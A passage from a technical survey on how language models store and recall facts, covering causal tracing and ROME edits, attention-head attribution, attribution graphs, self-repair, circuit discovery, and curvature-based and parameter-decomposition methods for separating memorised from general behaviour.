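If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J had memorised. For each fact, the paper measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well a ROME edit worked at each.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

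ROME worked so well at nearly every layer that there was little variation to explain, but the finding also held when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which closely resembles causal tracing.

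Part of the problem may be that tracing does not give each fact a stable location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower and found the peak at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find ... in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". The peak seems to depend on the wording as well as the fact.

Tracing can still help to show which layers are generally good to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared average tracing effects with average editing success across layers. The correlation was 0.98 in the model LLaDA but only 0.33 in the model Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. The 0.98 correlation does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because they asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose the layer to edit for that fact.

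In the paths Hochman and colleagues describe, the model has to transform the subject's vector several times. They suggest that an edit can therefore succeed at any necessary step, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. This would explain why the best layer to edit need not be the one that holds the fact.

However, it does not seem sufficient. In GPT-J, ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, including layers 17, 21 and 25 of 28. The first paths in LLaMA and Qwen usually end in the first quarter of the network. If GPT-J is similar, most of those later layers are not necessary steps. The alternative paths are another difficulty, because they could still lead to the old answer after an edit to the first path.

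Hase and colleagues had already suggested a simpler explanation, that an edit at one layer can override information from others. ROME's method supports this, because it optimises the new output v for the whole model's answer with all the other layers in place, so v only has to outweigh what those layers contribute. The edit need not find or remove the old fact. Overriding would explain why an edit works almost anywhere, while a fact could lack a single location because it is stored redundantly.

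Hochman and colleagues did not edit any weights, so their explanation remains untested. Editing the same facts at layers on and off their minimal paths would test it directly. If edits work mainly by overriding, they should work about equally well in both places.

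## Measuring several contributions to the same predicted token

Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override the contributions of other layers. The shared stream also lets researchers measure how much each component raises the model's score for "France" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". It is harder to tell whether two contributions reflect different reasons for the prediction or the same reason counted twice.

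### Where an attention head gets its contribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much one component adds to each token's logit. Because only differences between logits affect the predicted probabilities, researchers usually subtract the component's average contribution across the vocabulary or compare its contributions to two tokens.

A single number for an attention head can hide two contributions, because the head may read from both the subject and the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found a way to separate them. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its contribution to the logits is also a sum. Leaving out normalisation, it is

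sum over positions k of (attention weight on k × vector at k × the head's copying matrix × unembedding matrix)

Grouping the positions gives one part from the subject and another from the relation. For the prompt about the Eiffel Tower, head 22 in layer 23 of Pythia-2.8B added these amounts:

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.176 | 0.416 | 1.589 |
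| French | 1.229 | 0.305 | 1.531 |
| Paris | 1.081 | 0.347 | 1.427 |

This head would rank "French" first based on the subject alone. The relation adds just enough more to "France" to put it first. The totals are slightly lower than the sums of the two contributions, presumably because the head also attends a little to other positions.

The split shows where a head reads, but not where the information came from. The words "is in the country of" contributed most to "Italy" in a prompt about the Colosseum and most to "India" in one about the Taj Mahal, so earlier layers must have moved information about the subject to those words. Chughtai and colleagues warn that the split could mislead in longer prompts, where a model may store information at intermediate positions.

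### Four mechanisms behind one answer

Chughtai and colleagues used this method on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as an athlete's sport, a landmark's country and a food's main nutrient. They kept only facts whose right answer was among the model's ten highest-ranked tokens. They also had GPT-4 list other attributes for each subject and each relation, then filtered the lists by hand.

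Both kinds of attribute ranked high in the model's predictions. For the prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" came first, followed by "Belgium", which fits only the relation, and "Paris", which fits only the subject. For the prompt about Tom Brady's sport, "football" came first, "golf" third and "quarterback" fifth.

The researchers sorted the attention heads into three types to find the sources of these predictions. A head is a subject head for a relation if the subject accounts for more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer as the relation does, averaged over all prompts with that relation. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and a mixed head falls in between. The MLP layers at the last position are the fourth mechanism.

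Subject heads raise the scores of the subject's attributes even when the prompt asks for something else. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the score of "basketball" considerably. To see what these heads extract, the researchers applied the heads' matrices directly to the vectors of various subjects. One sport head returned "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "tennis" for Roger Federer, nothing for Stephen Hawking and "fight" for the Colosseum. A country head returned "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because of his surname, so a subject head's contribution need not come from a memorised fact about the person.

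Google DeepMind's team had identified head 20 in layer 16 as the main head that extracts an athlete's sport. It is also a subject head, which fits the team's finding that the sport could be read from the name alone.

Relation heads raise the scores of many possible answers without favouring the right one. The strongest relation head for sports raised "soccer" and "tennis", but also "violin", which is another thing people play. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes did not reduce performance on average, though for countries the right answer's lead shrank slightly. Relation heads also prefer certain answers whatever the subject, so part of their contribution may reflect how common a name is. The method does not separate this effect from the effect of the question.

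Mixed heads combine both roles, as in the table above. The MLP layers at the last position raise the scores of many possible answers, much as relation heads do. Earlier MLP layers at the subject's position instead look up the subject's attributes.

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered it. The researchers also cut the direct path from each mechanism to the logits and measured how much the loss rose:

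| Question | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Sport of an athlete | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Main nutrient of a food | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

The importance of each mechanism therefore varies greatly between relations.

### Whether the prediction is additive

These results meet the conditions that Chughtai and colleagues set for an additive prediction, in which different contributions together favour the right answer. But the outputs of the four mechanisms form only two groups, the subject's attributes and possible answers to the question, so they do not amount to four different reasons for the prediction. Subject heads and mixed heads also read the same vector for the subject, so an error in looking up its attributes would affect both.

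This finding changes the explanation of how a model selects one attribute from many. In the three-stage account, information about the relation guides what attention extracts from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for the kind of attribute they extract, and all of those heads concerned countries. Much of the selection seems to happen instead when the model sums the contributions, because a question about a country adds little support for "basketball".

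Earlier studies could miss the relation's contribution because they measured the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. If a relation head adds 2 to the logits of both "France" and "Spain", the difference does not change.

The dataset is small and selective. The researchers avoided synonyms, answers that repeat part of the subject's name, and answers whose first token does not identify them. This left mostly categories such as sports and countries, where the answers are common words. They also call the boundaries between head types somewhat arbitrary, since a head with a ratio of 11 is a subject head and one with a ratio of 9 is mixed.

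The researchers found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the larger Pythia model also showed a weakness of the rule. One of its heads attended only to the words "plays the sport of", yet it raised the score for "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the name, the head raised the same sports for everyone. The rule classifies this head as a relation head because of where it attends, even though its output carried information about the subject.

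Heads that read from the same place can also have different functions. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified two heads that carry a country's name to the end of a prompt about its capital. One of them can turn some country names into capitals with its own weights, even when it receives only the country's embedding, so it stores part of the facts. The other cannot do this and is active in many unrelated tasks, so it appears only to move information.

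### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

A single attention head or MLP layer can serve many purposes, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a way to trace smaller units. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the language model's MLP layers using features that are rarely active and easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they keep the original attention patterns and add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong. They can then calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and draw the result as an attribution graph.

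Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin" with 98% probability. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

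In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features that promote the names of capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also connected directly to features that promote "Austin". Co-occurrence in the training text could produce such a connection, as Im and colleagues found for other pairs of words.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. They suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual strength, and in some cases activated another group in its place:

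| Change | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Suppress the features that promote capitals | Texas |
| Replace Texas features with California features | Sacramento (97%) |
| Replace Texas features with Georgia features | Atlanta (78%) |

The model still named a state capital when the researchers removed the contribution from Dallas, but it was the wrong one, and the model named Texas when they removed the push towards capitals. The wrong capital belongs to the set of answers that Chughtai and colleagues described for the relation, and Texas belongs to their set for the subject.

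Replacing the Texas features with California features distinguishes the two routes. The Dallas features remained fully active, so if Claude had relied only on the direct association, it should still have answered "Austin". It answered "Sacramento" instead, which shows that the route through Texas exists in Claude and can determine the answer.

The evidence for the direct route is weaker because it rests on the connection in the graph, and none of these changes isolates that route. The replacement also does not show that the direct route is unimportant, because strongly negative Texas features could reduce support for "Austin" by more than the direct route adds. Setting those features to exactly zero would better measure what the direct route can do alone.

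Lindsey and colleagues present the Dallas graph as one of their successes and estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph also took the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of why heads attend where they do.

Other groups have since built the same kind of graph for open models. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared the features for a prompt that names Dallas with those for one that names Oakland instead, and also examined other prompts. In the early layers, 64% of features carried over to the new subject. The features that carried over were at layer 6 on average, while those that promote one particular answer were at around layer 16.

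### When the prompt contradicts the stored fact

The contributions to "France" and "Austin" support the same answer, which makes their relative strength hard to judge. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts in which two sources support different answers. For example, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. The model could answer "Warsaw" from memory or copy "London" from the prompt. They created 62,992 prompts by pairing each country with every other capital.

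The more often a country's name appeared in the training data, the more often the Pythia models gave the memorised capital, as we would expect if models store frequent facts more strongly. Larger models also relied more on memory, at first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then, as size increased, for rarer ones. The largest model compared had 2.8 billion parameters.

Models were less likely to copy the stated city when its name was common, such as Beijing, than when it was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. If frequency simply raised a name's logit, common names should have been easier to copy. Common names may be copied less because the models associate a well-known city strongly with its own country, which counts against the false statement. The study compared existing names without varying how often they appeared in training, so other differences between well-known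 and obscure cities could also contribute.

They then looked for the components behind each answer in Pythia-1.4B. For each of its 384 attention heads, they subtracted the head's contribution to the memorised capital from its contribution to the stated city. Head 7 in layer 15 consistently contributed more to the memorised capital, and a head in layer 19 contributed more to the stated city.

Multiplying the value vector of the memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers with the stated city from 26% to 86.2%. The share with the memorised capital fell from 43% to 4%, and the influence of training frequency disappeared. However, the negative factor makes the head suppress the answer it normally supports. The experiment shows that one head can control the outcome, but not that the memorised answer normally depends on it to this extent.

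Making the model rely on memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers from 43% to only 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough because the MLP layers also store facts.

The memory head seems to specialise in one category, like the subject heads in the larger Pythia model. Its weights mostly promote geographical words. On CounterFact, a dataset with facts about companies, people and other subjects, the same change produced fewer memorised and stated answers and more invalid ones, so the head did not act as a general switch between memory and context.

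### Backups that hide a component's importance

Removing a component can understate how much the prediction depends on it, because other components can compensate. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads do most to copy that name to the output.

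In the intact model, the logit of "Mary" was 2.57 higher than that of "John" on average across such prompts. Removing the three heads reduced this margin only to 2.29. This small drop understates their importance, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The effect of removing the three heads and the backups together was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

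An artificial example shows why measurements on the intact model can miss a backup. Suppose that a main component adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and that a backup adds

ReLU(1.5 − the main component's contribution)

Suppose a main component adds 2 to the predicted token's logit, and a backup contributes only when the main component is removed. While the main component works, removing the backup changes nothing, just as removing an irrelevant component would. If we remove the main component, the backup adds 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5. Removing both lowers it by 2. Gong and colleagues proved that no score based only on a component's activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

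Their solution is to measure the effect of removing each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them. A backup is a component whose effect grows:

backup score = effect of removal without the main heads − effect of removal with them

In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much, the ranking was no better than chance.

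The method also identified useful backups in eight other models when the researchers tested them on repeated sequences. Across four kinds of mechanism, however, the score correlated only weakly with how much each head repaired (0.12 on average). Gong and colleagues did not test factual recall, but earlier work had found self-repair there, as Chughtai and colleagues note. Chughtai and colleagues therefore cut only the direct paths to the logits, so that later components would still receive the original outputs and would not compensate.

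Direct logit attribution therefore measures what a component adds to the token's logit in the intact model, while removal measures how well the model predicts the token without that component. A head can add a lot and still be dispensable, or add nothing until another head fails. Hochman and colleagues found similar redundancy in the alternative layer paths for a single fact.

### Different circuits for one computation

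A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that can perform a task nearly as well as the whole model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding different circuits for common and rare words means that a model has two mechanisms. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a control condition with a natural mix of frequencies. They used an algorithm that removes connections one at a time, as long as the output changes little. Three runs per condition gave 75 circuits in all.

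The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more connections, and in all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Separate runs on the same band therefore still found largely different circuits.

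Makou and colleagues next added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core shared by all the conditions. The benefit for other bands was 81 to 97% as large as for the band in which the connections had been found. Connections that performed a special computation for rare words should have improved accuracy mainly on those words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal vectors between bands also suggested that the model represents rare and common words interchangeably in this task.

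The search algorithm may explain this. When several connections can do the same job, the algorithm can remove some as long as enough others remain, and small differences in the data affect which ones it keeps. The researchers could see this only with a strict test that kept only the selected connections. Keeping every outgoing connection of each included component raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the effect.

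To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task where one cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt and another required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised mapping. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the circuits differed in structure and function. Copying and recall can therefore be distinct mechanisms, as the conflict between London and Warsaw also suggests.

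The tests for word frequency gave a negative result, but they could have missed a very small advantage and did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, but neither task requires the model to recall a fact.

### Counting distinct contributions

The number of components that raise the model's score for "France" doesn't reliably show how many different computations support that prediction. Two heads that both map "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" might be duplicates, and a circuit with different heads might perform the same computation. To show that two contributions are distinct, researchers need to find a change that affects only one of them, or show that one cannot replace the other.

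The subject and relation contributions pass the first of these tests in Pythia-2.8B. Changing the athlete changes which sport the subject heads promote, but hardly affects the relation heads. The two kinds of head also promote different wrong answers. The evidence for further divisions, such as between relation heads and MLP layers, is weaker because both promote much the same words.

Counting features instead of components has the same difficulty, because the features depend on the replacement model. A joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others gives addition as an example. Attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of numbers, whereas other methods suggest that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. If a model stores facts in the geometry of its vectors, as Ravfogel and colleagues propose, an attribution graph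 might similarly split one structure into many apparent features.

The Dallas graph raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because its "Texas" is a group of several features that the researchers combined by hand. The graph therefore doesn't show how many independent contributions support "Austin", but we can test whether anything supports "Austin" independently of Texas. The backup score could be used in the same way for factual recall. If removing the subject heads made some mixed heads increase the right answer's logit more, they would be partly substituting for the subject heads, and adding up the heads' shares of the logit would overstate the number of independent contributions.

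## Separating memorised from general behaviour in the weights

Attribution graphs and direct logit attribution explain one prediction at a time. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have instead tried to divide up the weights, which stay the same for every prompt. One of their methods ranks directions in the weights by how much the model's predictions depend on them across many texts. Another splits each weight matrix into small parts and estimates which parts the model needs at each token.

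### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Suppose we move a trained model's weights a small distance ε in some direction. Near a minimum of the loss, the loss rises by about

½ × curvature × ε²

where the curvature is the second derivative of the loss in that direction. With ε = 0.1, a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5, and one with curvature 1 raises it by 0.005.

Earlier studies had found that memorised examples have high curvature. A model that has stored one exact passage needs precise weights to reproduce it, so a small change makes the loss on that passage jump. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that averaging over many examples reverses the ranking, because each memorised example depends on different directions:

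| Direction | Curvature when in use | Examples that use it | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites one passage | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Part of a shared mechanism | 1 | All | 1 |

Directions that are flat on average are therefore a natural place to look for memorised text.

### Ranking directions with K-FAC

A complete description of curvature needs an entry for every pair of weights. A matrix of 4,000 by 10,000 has 40 million weights, which makes 1.6 quadrillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method that James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces them with two much smaller matrices. If a is the vector that enters the weight matrix at some token position and g is the gradient of the loss at its output, these are

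A = average of aaᵀ  G = average of ggᵀ

A and G each have perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the data vary along it. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then their outer product uvᵀ is a direction in weight space whose average curvature is roughly λ × μ. The curvature is high if the inputs often have a large component along v and the loss is sensitive to changes in the output along u.

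The weight matrix is exactly equal to a weighted sum of these outer products. They have the same form as the terms of an associative memory, but their vectors come from statistics of the whole dataset rather than from single facts.

Merullo and colleagues calculated A and G for the MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, using about 20 million tokens. This step requires no list of memorised passages. They then compared ordinary text with passages the model had memorised, meaning that it reproduced 48 tokens exactly after a 64-token prompt. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Both kinds of text therefore activate directions at both ends of the ranking, but to different degrees.

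### Removing the flat directions

To edit the model, the researchers kept just enough of the most curved directions to account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. They did this in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
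|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Flat directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet, an existing method, uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. It worked well on passages like those examples, but the model could still recite most of the quotations. The researchers found the directions for the curvature edit without such examples, although they did use memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

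The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text by 20%, so it removed more than recitation. Removing small singular values, a method similar to the truncation that made "Spain" more likely after "Madrid is located in", suppressed recitation about as well. The recitation scores for this model are therefore weak evidence that curvature is a better guide than component size. The difference was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter version, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after small singular values were removed.

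An experiment with images gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers controlled what the network had to memorise. They trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the images had random labels. The edit reduced the share of these images given their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network must already have had a general way to recognise most of the mislabelled images, which the memorised labels had been overriding.

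Some passages remained accessible in the edited language model. When the researchers shifted the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Some very common texts also survived. The model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, but after the first line of the witches' chant in *Macbeth* it only repeated "toil and trouble". We would expect some common texts to survive if a text that appears often enough raises the average curvature of the directions that store it.

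### Facts, arithmetic and logic after the edit

The same edit had very different effects on other tasks:

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia with the Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.3% | 85.4% | 99% |
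| Evaluating logical expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The two trivia rows are the most informative comparison. The edited model could still parse a trivia question and produce a short answer when given the relevant page, so most of its drop in performance when answering from memory must come from impaired recall.

Accuracy seems to have fallen most on rare facts. It fell by 78% in relative terms for companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. But the ranking by frequency is rough, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model and actually measures how easily a linear map can extract each relation.

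A model can lose memorised passages without losing many facts. BalancedSubnet lowered the trivia score only from 78.0 to 76.6%. But it also left most quotations intact, so the drop may be small because the method removed less.

The fall in arithmetic performance is harder to explain, because we usually think of addition as following a rule. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the answers to common sums, as it memorises facts, or that it may calculate them with a precise mechanism it uses for little other text.

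The mathematics score also fell on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, from 23.4 to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%, so the question format does not explain the drop. But the need to get several steps right could exaggerate it. If a solution takes four calculations and each is still right 90% of the time, only about two thirds of solutions remain correct, which is close to the share kept on GSM8K. The larger drop in mathematics is therefore not evidence that arithmetic depends on flat directions more than facts do.

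### Memorised or just rarely used

Average curvature depends on both what a direction does and how often the model uses it. Suppose a general rule for addition matters in one example in 10,000 and has a curvature of 100 there. Its average is 0.01, a tenth of the average for the memorised passage in the first table. An edit that removes the passage because of its low average curvature would remove the rule too.

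A drop in accuracy after an edit is therefore not enough to show that the model had memorised the answers. A better test would include unusual sums, such as those of six-digit numbers. A large model could memorise the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but not of all pairs of six-digit numbers. If the edit harmed two-digit and six-digit addition equally, it would be more likely to have damaged a general rule for adding than memorised answers.

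Merullo and colleagues have evidence that the damaged tasks rely on the removed directions and are not merely fragile. In the edited layers, arithmetic and trivia questions activated the flat directions more than ordinary text did, relative to the curved ones. Across tasks, this pattern roughly predicted how much accuracy fell. A task's survival is weaker evidence that it didn't use any of those directions, because self-repair may have compensated for their loss.

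### Which parts of a matrix a token needs

K-FAC gives each direction one value for the whole dataset, so it cannot show what the model uses to predict a particular word. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, estimate this with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into rank-one subcomponents, which are outer products again:

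W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the input along its vector V and writes its output along its vector U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition. But countless sets of outer products add up to the same matrix, so the researchers need a further condition to pick out a meaningful set.

That condition concerns causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position. A second network estimates it. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it can do without it. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

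mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, and the model's output should stay nearly the same regardless. Training looks for subcomponents that meet this condition while as few as possible are important at any position.

Every combination of removals has to preserve the output. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together could miss that these two matter. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, which shows that the model uses both. The earlier *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tried random values of r. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that disrupt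 the output most.

The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each position. Keeping only those raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The subcomponents that the method labels unimportant therefore still contribute somewhat to the model's predictions.

### Narrow subcomponents and false lookup tables

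A method that looks for rarely used parts of a model can create the appearance of memorisation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a decomposition has a separate component for each training text. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and counts as unimportant on all others. Together, the components form a lookup table that matches the model on all the training data, even if the model learned general rules. The adversary rules out this solution because it can switch on the components for other texts and ruin the output.

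The number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight. (This count used a stricter threshold than the one behind the figure of 10,000.) Transcoders, the replacement layers behind attribution graphs, used nearly all their features at both sizes tested. A narrow subcomponent is therefore better evidence of a narrow mechanism in the model than a narrow transcoder feature.

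Six subcomponents in one of the model's MLP matrices respond almost only to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to other colons. Unlike a memorised fact, which concerns one subject, an emoticon is a pattern that many texts share. Bushnaq and colleagues did not look for subcomponents that store individual facts.

Their method might also miss many of them. A subcomponent counted towards the 10,000 only if its average importance was above one in a million, so one that the model needed at only one position in two million would not count. The researchers also left out the embeddings, which hold more than half of this model's parameters. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that embeddings can store facts in small transformers.

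### Two pathways to one word

The decomposition can also show how different parts of the weights support the same token. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The two largest contributions came from separate pathways. One used attention in the last layer to carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other detected that "lost" was a verb and made pronouns more likely. Removing one subcomponent from the first pathway changed the top prediction to "his", which can follow the verb but doesn't match the princess's gender. This division resembles the one between subject and relation in the "France" example.

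Six subcomponents from these pathways were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895. That is higher than in the full model, which suggests the six leave out pathways supporting other words. When the adversary could bring those pathways back, the probability fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443. A short list of parts that can produce an answer may therefore leave out much of how the model arrives at it.

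A second example roughly tests whether two contributions are additive. After "<u,v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP subcomponent reduced this to 0.158, removing another reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The separate removals lowered the log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint removal lowered them by 3.22. The two effects are almost exactly additive, although one of the subcomponents also feeds into the other's pathway. If either had been a backup for the other, the joint effect would have been clearly larger than the sum.

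### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent has a specific function, changing it should have a specific effect. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote the output vector of one emoticon subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They also chose the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it.

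A later experiment at Goodfire removed the same model's ability to predict German by changing a single number, the strength of one subcomponent in an attention layer. Training this number on four German tokens, along with English text to preserve the model's English predictions, was enough to find a suitable value. The loss on German rose to about 10.8 nats, as high as for a uniform guess over the vocabulary, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices, needed 32 German tokens to match this result. The comparison favours the single-number method, because the decomposition had already been fitted to data that included German text and the researcher had used German text to select the subcomponent.

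The first attempt adjusted 16 subcomponents and also ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. Most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general. Adjusting the single subcomponent barely affected French and Spanish but still damaged Italian, and the texts that activated it suggested that it did not respond only to German.

The edit shows that this subcomponent responds to German and can disrupt it, but not that it stores the model's knowledge of German, which could be elsewhere. The best value was negative, so the edit reversed the subcomponent's usual effect, as Yu and colleagues did when they multiplied an attention head by −0.7. Making the subcomponent much stronger also pushed the model's predictions on German close to chance. A model that had only forgotten German could still predict punctuation and names, which would give it a lower loss than a uniform guess.

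### Different units, different scales

Both methods break a weight matrix into outer products, but they mean different things by a unit:

| | Curvature ranking | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | Statistics of inputs and gradients | Training |
| Can units overlap? | No, all are at right angles | Yes |
| Units for a matrix of 768 by 3,072 | About 2.4 million | At most 3,584 |
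| What the method measures | Average curvature over a dataset | Importance at each token position |

K-FAC directions are at right angles to each other, so they cannot match facts one to one if a model stores those facts in superposition. A single fact will then usually be spread over many directions. We can therefore use the ranking to study memorised material as a whole, but it is poorly suited to isolating one fact.

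Subcomponents can overlap, so one could in principle hold a single fact, but there are too few of them for a model full of facts to store most of its facts this way. At 2 bits per parameter, the 28 million weights outside the embeddings could store 56 million bits, or about 5,600 bits for each subcomponent in use. If a fact takes 10 bits, that is enough for hundreds of facts per subcomponent.

Superposition also makes it harder to tell what the model is using. If 10,000 inactive facts each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random, their total is only around 1. But an adversary that removes only the negative half leaves a total of 5,000 × 0.01, or 50, which would make all of these facts look important. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise this problem and test their decomposition with an adversary that must use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts. Even so, the output was fairly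 stable only when the adversary had about 20 search steps, and it broke down at 160. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

Scale limits both lines of evidence. The curvature edits have been applied to models with up to 7 billion parameters, while the full decomposition covers a model about a hundred times smaller, which may have memorised few facts. A model trained on synthetic biographies would allow a direct comparison, because researchers would know every fact in its training data and how often each appeared.

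## Checking small-model predictions in the training of large models

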